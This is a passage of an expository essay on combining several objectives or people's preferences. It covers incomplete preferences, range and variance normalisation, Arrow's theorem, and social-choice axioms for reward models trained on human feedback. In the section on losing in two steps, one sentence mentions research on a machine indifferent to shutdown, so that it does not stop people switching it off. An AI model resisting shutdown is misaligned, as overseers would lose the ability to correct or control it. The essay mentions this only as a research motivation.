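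The best policy may also depend on where the robot is likely to start. Suppose crossing the drive always carries a 2 per cent risk, and saves seven minutes from the front door but four from the back. If half of all trips start at each door, the robot should always cross from the front, which uses up the risk limit, and never from the back. If every trip started at the back, it should cross half the time. So a robot that starts at the back door and recalculates with a fresh limit will abandon its original plan of never crossing from there.

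Strict priority has neither problem. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which constraints violate in addition to continuity. The rule that protected Bob's minimum return violated independence in the same way.

### Ranking plans only where the objectives agree

A designer can have the robot rank one plan above another only when both Alice and Bob do, instead of putting Alice above Bob. This gives up the completeness axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who introduced the axiom, called it "very dubious" whether it was an appropriate idealisation, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed the first systematic theory of expected utility that doesn't need it. He considered all the axioms implausible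 as descriptions of people, but found only completeness hard to accept as a norm.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can replace the single one. Lottery p ranks at least as high as q exactly when

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every utility function u in the set.

Their theorem keeps the other axioms and requires a strong form of continuity, meaning that if a ranking of two lotteries holds as both change gradually towards a limit, it also holds at the limit. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker form, which applies only to mixtures of fixed lotteries, is enough when there are finitely many outcomes but not always when there are infinitely many.

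Suppose the set contains Alice's and Bob's utilities for the summer projects from the discussion of maximin. Then the coin toss, worth (5, 5), is better than the small version of both projects, worth (4, 4). The garden at (10, 0), the kitchen at (0, 10) and the toss are unranked against each other.

Adding half of Alice's utility plus half of Bob's to the set does not change the ranking, because this sum is at least as high for one plan as for another whenever both of their utilities are. The same is true of any other sum with nonnegative weights. The incomplete ranking therefore contains exactly the comparisons that hold under all such weights. A designer who knows more about the weights can rank more plans. If Alice's share of the weight lies between 40 and 60 per cent, a garden worth 10 to her ranks above a dinner worth 5 to Bob under every allowed weight. If the dinner is worth 10 to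 him, the two plans remain unranked.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions two interpretations of a set of utility functions. The set may describe one person who is unsure about their future tastes, or a decision maker made up of several agents.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* proves a general form of Harsanyi's theorem. Under Pareto indifference, the aggregate is still a linear function of the individual representations, but both the representations and the weights may be lists. If Alice has strict priority over Bob, her weight is (1, 0) and his is (0, 1), so the sum lists her value followed by his. If the robot ranks plans only when Alice and Bob agree, the weights are the same, but one list ranks above another only if no entry is lower and at least one is higher.

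### The Pareto set still requires a choice

The plans that no other plan beats under this unanimous ranking form the Pareto set. Teoh and colleagues point out that this set contains a best plan for any utility function that increases with every objective. The robot can therefore discard the other plans before anyone chooses the weights.

But the Pareto set may exclude very few options. Suppose the robot either gardens or cooks on each of 20 evenings, and each job has the same value to the one owner who cares about it. Any gain for Alice is an equal loss for Bob, so all of the roughly one million schedules are in the Pareto set. If Alice and Bob choose from it, they have to weigh gardening against cooking themselves. If they are out, the robot still has to act, because doing nothing is worse than every schedule in the set.

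The robot can't treat unranked plans as ties. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

A common rule, maximality, permits any option unless the agent prefers another available option to it. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposes a different rule, Strong Maximality.

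Uncertainty makes it harder to choose a rule. Suppose a coin toss has assigned the garden project to one sealed envelope and the kitchen project to the other, and the robot will carry out the project in the envelope it picks. Someone then slightly improves the project in the left envelope, so it is worth 11 instead of 10.

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Garden (11, 0) | Kitchen (0, 10) |
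| Tails | Kitchen (0, 11) | Garden (10, 0) |
| Expected | (5.5, 5.5) | (5, 5) |

The left envelope offers the same chances as the right one, but of better projects. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires the robot to pick the left one, even though, however the coin landed, neither envelope's project is ranked above the other's. The set of utilities supports this conclusion, since the left envelope has higher expected utility for both Alice and Bob.

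### Losing in two steps

A rule that looks harmless at each step can still lead to a loss. Suppose the robot has planned a full day in the garden and accepts any change it doesn't rank as worse.

| Step | Current plan | Offer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full garden (10, 0) | Dinner (0, 10) | Unranked |
| 2 | Dinner (0, 10) | Short garden (9, 0) | Unranked |

The robot accepts both offers and ends up with the short garden, which is worse for Alice than the original plan and no better for Bob. An agent with fixed positive weights would never accept both offers. To do so, it would have to value dinner at least as highly as the full garden and the short garden at least as highly as dinner, but it values the short garden less than the full one.

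The robot can avoid the loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. At the second step it would keep the dinner, because the new offer is worse than the full garden it gave up. A robot that had started with the dinner could accept the same offer, so the rule makes choices depend on the past.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule of this kind, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to prevent an agent from foreseeably making itself worse off. The rule compares whole plans instead of single moves. The article distinguishes unexploitability, where nobody can force the agent into a sure loss, from the stronger opportunism, where the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Defenders of incomplete preferences conclude that an agent can avoid sure losses without a complete ranking.

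Critics reply that such an agent ends up acting as if its ranking were complete. In the example, the robot that turned down the full garden now acts as if dinner were better than the short one. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the proposed rule only moves this drift to the beginning, when the agent picks its plan. The dispute matters to researchers who want a machine with no preference between continuing to run and shutting down, in the hope that it won't try to stop people from switching it off.

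How much freedom remains depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose that on Monday it can choose between the full garden and dinner, and on Tuesday between the short garden and dinner.

| Monday | Tuesday | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Short garden | 9 | 10 |
| Full garden | Dinner | 10 | 10 |

If the robot treats the days separately, dinner on Monday and the short garden on Tuesday are each permissible, but together they are worse than the other schedule. A robot that plans both days at once has to rule this combination out. If it can also randomise, every plan it may still choose maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's returns. The critics are therefore right about a robot that plans all its decisions in advance, although its ranking doesn't determine which weights it will appear to have. If the robot treats its decisions separately, the defenders are right,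 but its choices can add up to a schedule that is worse than another it could have chosen.

### Learning from people who won't choose

Developers usually train machines on people's comparisons of two recordings, and they often discard pairs that people can't rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that these pairs are informative because they show where objectives conflict. Their framework lets people answer that the first recording is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable.

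Other recent methods avoid the fourth answer. According to Drago and colleagues, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) ask for comparisons under stated weights, *LEMUR* asks about each objective separately, and Cherukuri and Lala (2025) assume that people apply hidden weights before they answer.

Allowing the fourth answer, "incomparable", makes learning harder. Training usually minimises a loss that measures how badly a model predicts people's answers. A convex loss has no false minimum where training can get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model of the four answers has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives. Intuitively, "incomparable" should be likely when the recordings differ strongly in opposite directions, whichever recording favours Alice, and unlikely when they are nearly equal. But a convex loss would make "incomparable" at least as likely for nearly equal recordings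 as for the less likely of the two extremes.

Their own model extends the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula that turns a difference in utility into a probability of preferring one option. The sum of the differences across objectives determines which recording people are likely to call better, and a wider spread among the differences makes "incomparable" a more likely answer. The model therefore gives the objectives equal weight, although it is meant to represent people who won't weigh them.

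Even with unlimited data, we can't fully determine the objectives. Suppose the first recording is better for Alice by 6 and worse for Bob by 2. The model predicts the same answers if the recording is better for Alice by 4 and makes no difference to Bob, provided that people are twice as sensitive to conflict. The differences add up to 4 in both cases, and the gap between them falls from 8 to 4, which cancels the doubled sensitivity. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether Bob loses anything.

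The data do determine the sum of the rewards, so a developer can always recover the policies that are best under equal weights. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weights under the learned rewards is also best for some weights under the true rewards, though the method may miss part of the true Pareto set. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same answers, and policies for weights far from equal are only approximately Pareto optimal. With more than three, Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous.

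The evidence so far is mostly mathematical, with one small grid world as an illustration. The model also assumes that "incomparable" always expresses a conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also give this answer because a question is ambiguous or they lack information. A developer who can't tell these cases apart would treat them all as conflicts between objectives.

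## Setting the weights, and combining rankings alone

A weighted sum needs a common unit for the objectives, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply one. Suppose a taxi gets a reward of −1 for each minute of delay and −1 for each kilowatt-hour of energy. With weights of 1 each, it will use up to one extra kilowatt-hour to save a minute. If an engineer starts recording delays in seconds and keeps the same weights, the taxi will use up to 60 extra kilowatt-hours to save a minute. Dividing the weight on punctuality by 60 restores the old behaviour.

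Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, because w × 10r = 10w × r. Equal weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales of the rewards. The taxi's operator can set these scales, but Alice and Bob have no operator to do so, so a designer may want a rule that derives the scales from their preferences.

### Range normalisation

The simplest rule, which economists call relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities for each option. Suppose the robot has three plans, X, Y and Z.

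| Plan | Alice | Bob | Alice, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive this rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between the options' utilities on the scale from 0 to 1. Bob finds Y as good as a 60 per cent chance of Z with X otherwise, so he prefers Y to X with a strength of 0.6. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the aggregate must be indifferent too.

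By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate is a weighted sum of the rescaled utilities. If moving from one lottery to another raises Alice's rescaled utility by s and lowers Bob's by s, the sum changes by w₁s − w₂s. Impartiality requires this change to be zero, so the weights must be equal. The proof needs independent prospects, the condition that made Harsanyi's weights unique, to guarantee that such a pair of lotteries exists for any two people.

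*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the same rule from weakened versions of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used to study voting. The main change is to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's version requires the aggregate ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, while the weakened version lets it also depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other.

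*Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) combines a weak form of the same condition with two other axioms. Anonymity requires the rule to ignore who holds which preferences, and extended Pareto requires that if two separate groups each prefer one option to another, the merged group does too. This derivation is less secure, because Karni and Weymark report a later counterexample to a result used in the 1998 version of the proof.

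A rule that follows from axioms can still be unfair. If Alice has strong preferences and Bob barely cares what the robot does, range normalisation gives his preferences the same range as hers. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They defend the scale as an ethical judgement, which also lets them avoid Sen's and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi.

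### How a bad option changes the winner

Now suppose someone adds a plan W that is worth 0 to Alice and −30 to Bob, such as knocking down his kitchen.

| Plan | Alice, rescaled | Bob, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The robot switches from Y to X, although neither owner has changed their mind about either plan and nobody wants W. Bob's range has grown from 10 to 40, so his preference for Y over X has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15. Alice's preference for X is still 0.5.

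Dhillon and Mertens open their paper by quoting a writer who accepts this consequence. If comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences alone, the strength of a preference can only be measured against other options, so those options can't be irrelevant.

Bob can also gain by lying. If he reports that W is worth 0 to him instead of −30, his range is 10 again and the robot chooses Y, which he prefers. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about combining utility functions, states that every non-dictatorial normalisation that leads to Pareto-optimal choices has both defects.

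### Variance normalisation

Range normalisation depends only on the two most extreme options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), using an example about moral uncertainty, where the objectives are moral theories and the weights are someone's confidence in them. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

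The same thing can happen in the household. Suppose there are 100 plans. Alice values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Bob values one plan at 0, 49 at 0.48, 49 at 0.52 and one at 1. Both ranges are already 1, so range normalisation changes nothing. If the robot chooses between two plans that Bob values at 0.48 and 0.52, and Alice disagrees with him, her preference counts 25 times as much as his (a difference of 1 against 0.04). Other measures of spread reduce this imbalance.

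| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Force of Alice's preference relative to Bob's |
|---|---|
| Range | 25 |
| Variance | 3.7 |
| Average difference between two options | 2.0 |
| Average distance from the median | 1.5 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues choose among such measures by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories someone finds equally credible should have equal influence on decisions. They make the principle precise in two ways. Under reasonable assumptions, the first version leads to range, variance or distance from the median, and the second leads to variance or the average difference. They tentatively prefer variance because only it appears in both.

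Geometry helps explain why several measures qualify. Each can be read as the distance between a set of preferences and complete indifference, which would value every option the same. If distance means the largest gap, it depends on the range. If it means the total gap, it is the total distance from the median, and if it means straight-line distance, it is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Equal say therefore doesn't settle the scale until someone has chosen a measure of distance.

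Variance normalisation is sensitive to duplicate options, a weakness that range normalisation lacks. Listing the same garden in ten paint colours, when no owner cares about the colour, leaves the ranges unchanged but can change the variances and thus each owner's influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to this kind of cloning among its axioms for comparing these methods.

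Variance doesn't solve the problem with W either. If the robot calculates variance over the available plans, Y scores 2.68 to X's 2.45 before W is added, but 1.59 to X's 2.41 afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the scales once, over every decision the agent might face, weighted by how likely each was before the agent learned anything. This also allows some decisions to matter more to one theory than to another, as a lie matters more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. But the method is hard to apply, because few people could say where tonight's dinner falls among all the options they might ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want a standard for which choices are correct, even if nobody can use it to make decisions.

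They also consider the reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This reply is stronger for the taxi than for Alice and Bob. Fairness does not require giving energy use as much influence as punctuality, so an operator who cares little about energy should give it a small weight.

### Arrow's theorem for several objectives

If a robot weights its objectives equally and rescales their utilities separately for each pair of options, it in effect takes a majority vote among the objectives. With only two options, every objective that distinguishes them gives 1 to the better and 0 to the worse, so the option that more objectives favour has the higher sum.

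| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Motorway | Ring road | High street |
| Time | Ring road | High street | Motorway |
| Energy | High street | Motorway | Ring road |

Safety and energy favour the motorway over the ring road, safety and time favour the ring road over the high street, and time and energy favour the high street over the motorway. The combined ranking is a cycle, as it was for Jackson and Yariv's three voters choosing between streams of consumption.

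Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. He had people in mind, but his proof doesn't depend on who or what holds the rankings. With at least three options and a finite number of objectives, no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the combined ranking is complete and transitive.
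- Pareto: if every objective ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the objectives rank those two.
- No dictator: no single objective has all its strict preferences adopted whatever the others are.

Unrestricted domain is hard to reject, even for one taxi with three fixed objectives. Each trip offers new routes, and so a new combination of rankings, and the rule has to work for all of them. The condition against dictators is easier to reject. A rule that gives safety strict priority makes safety a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it satisfies the other four conditions.

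More information about the objectives can also remove the impossibility, for example if the operator can put a dollar value on each one. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing each objective's utilities for lotteries isn't enough, because their scales remain arbitrary.

| Route | Safety | Time | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Ring road | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| High street | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

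The three objectives rank the routes as before, but the totals can't form a cycle. Adding a fourth route wouldn't change the order of the first three, since each route's total depends only on that route's row.

Aggregation rules differ in the information they need. A weighted sum needs gains and losses to be comparable across objectives, while maximin and leximin need levels to be comparable. A product like Nash's needs only positive values and a meaningful zero for each objective.

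### May's experiment

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May tested whether people produce such cycles when they combine several criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

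Each partner beats another on two of the three criteria, so a student who counted criteria would choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Seventeen students made these three choices. Careless answers should have produced the opposite cycle about as often, but no student produced it, so the seventeen were probably counting criteria or doing something close to it.

The other 45 students had transitive preferences. Of these, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence and 12 by looks. We can't tell from their choices whether these 33 gave one criterion strict priority or weighed all three and reached the same order. The experiment shows that combining criteria can produce intransitive choices even when the ranking on each criterion is transitive. But it used only one set of three imaginary partners, so it gives little idea of how common such cycles are elsewhere.

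### What a reward model does with disagreement

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a single reward to all the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. If the people disagree, or judge by different standards, the fitting procedure is an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it as one.

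The procedure also sets the weights, giving one group twice the weight of another if it supplies twice as many comparisons. Developers who instead fit a separate reward to each objective have to choose the weights. Xiong and Singh note that earlier work usually assumes these are known. They propose estimating an objective's weight from how often people mention it in their feedback, but people may mention a flaw often because it is easy to notice.

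Separate rewards don't have a common scale either. In the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of people prefer one answer to another, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 90 per cent of people agree on which of two answers is safer, and 60 per cent agree on which is funnier. The fitted differences are 2.20 for safety and 0.41 for humour. The safety difference is larger because more people agree about safety, whether or not they care more about it.

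Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the reward can take any form, a model fitted to people's pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count (reported in Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*). This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. To see why the model follows it, suppose people compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, and a higher reward always means more predicted wins. Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

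Suppose three people rank answer A above B and B above C, while two people rank B above C and C above A.

| Answer | Borda points | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although three of the five people put A first. Without C, A would win by three votes to two. Everyone ranks C below B, yet including C in the data changes the answer the model learns to give from A to B, just as plan W changed the robot's choice. Developers who add a weak answer to the comparisons may therefore change the ranking of the good ones.

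Near-duplicates of an answer can distort the count in a similar way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues that a reweighted version of the fitting procedure can avoid this distortion.

### When the model overrules everyone

Borda count at least satisfies the Pareto condition. But a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features of the answers, which limits the rankings it can produce. Ge and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of features, and assume that each voter also ranks answers by such a sum. They test two axioms:

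- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that the model can produce, the model produces it.

They prove that fitting violates both axioms for a large class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The violations occur even when every voter ranks all the answers, so collecting more comparisons of the same answers won't necessarily prevent them.

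Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness as the voters, so the result applies directly to an agent with several objectives. In an example adapted from both papers, the two principles are thoroughness, which scores an answer by its detail plus its clarity, and brevity, which ranks less detailed answers higher. The data contain twice as many comparisons under thoroughness as under brevity, and include a near copy of each answer.

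| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Thoroughness | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near copy of C | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Both principles rank the copy above C, but the model gives the copy a lower reward. The two principles rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and the best fit puts B halfway between the others. Detail alone puts B there, so clarity gets almost no weight. The comparison between C and its copy could correct the mistake, but the two answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

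Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the reward to the majority's preference on each pair instead of to every vote. This satisfies majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They prove that no rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are weighted sums of features. A reward of this form must sometimes contradict a majority, and majority preferences alone don't show which majorities are unanimous and which are narrow.

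Ge and colleagues' rule uses the Copeland score, the number of other answers that an answer beats by majority. It fills the ranking from the top, at each position picking the highest-scoring remaining answer for which some weighted sum of features can produce the ranking so far and still respect every unanimous preference. They prove that the rule satisfies both axioms. It also puts an answer first if most voters do, and never demotes the winner because a voter has moved it up.

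Applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which option each majority prefers, but developers can only estimate this from the few comparisons they collect per person. The rule also assumes that a weighted sum of features can reproduce each voter's ranking. Ge and colleagues present the work as a way to evaluate training methods and didn't test whether their rule produces better models.

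### Results from 2026

Making the reward model more flexible doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both, even with two features and three voters. Their proof uses enough answers that the polynomial can't fit every possible set of rewards, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, and a suitable limit on their parameters, can violate Pareto optimality. These theorems show that violations are possible but don't estimate how often they occur, and the networks are much simpler than the language models used to compute rewards.

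Changing the data works better. Each comparison has a direction and a length, which are the direction and size of the difference between the two answers' features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum of features satisfies Pareto optimality, even for answers outside the data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two voters want different things.

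With such data, how well a reward fits a voter depends only on the size of its weights and how closely they point in the voter's direction. If a change that every voter wants lowered the reward, one could turn the weights towards that change without making them larger. This would improve the fit for every voter, so the original weights can't have been the best.

In the example with thoroughness and brevity, the comparison between C and its copy would count as much as the others if every comparison had the same length. Developers can rescale lengths during training, but covering all directions evenly is much harder with hundreds of features. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail if the directions are covered evenly but the lengths vary. Majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

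Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead impose the axioms directly. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some of these to break it, but never a unanimous one. Unlike Ge and colleagues, they don't assume that voters' own rankings fit the features.

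The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a developer can use only the weighted sum for new answers. Choosing the smallest corrections doesn't always give the best sum. In one of the paper's examples, with four answers, it gives a sum that reverses four of the six preferences, while another sum reverses only two. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the sum for the preferences it gets wrong.

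Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. Each group of five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and scored the weighted sums without the corrections.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
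|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Corrections plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Standard fitting therefore overrules unanimous groups on real data, though rarely, and overrules majorities much more often. The best method reduced the total by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92 per cent, and took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 for Bradley–Terry.

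The comparison favours the new methods because they minimise errors on the same preferences that the table counts, whereas Bradley–Terry fits every vote, including the minority's. Each statement also had 768 features, enough for a model to fit many of these preferences without learning anything that carries over to new statements. To find out whether the new methods would respect unanimous preferences in use, the researchers would have to score them on questions that weren't used to fit them.
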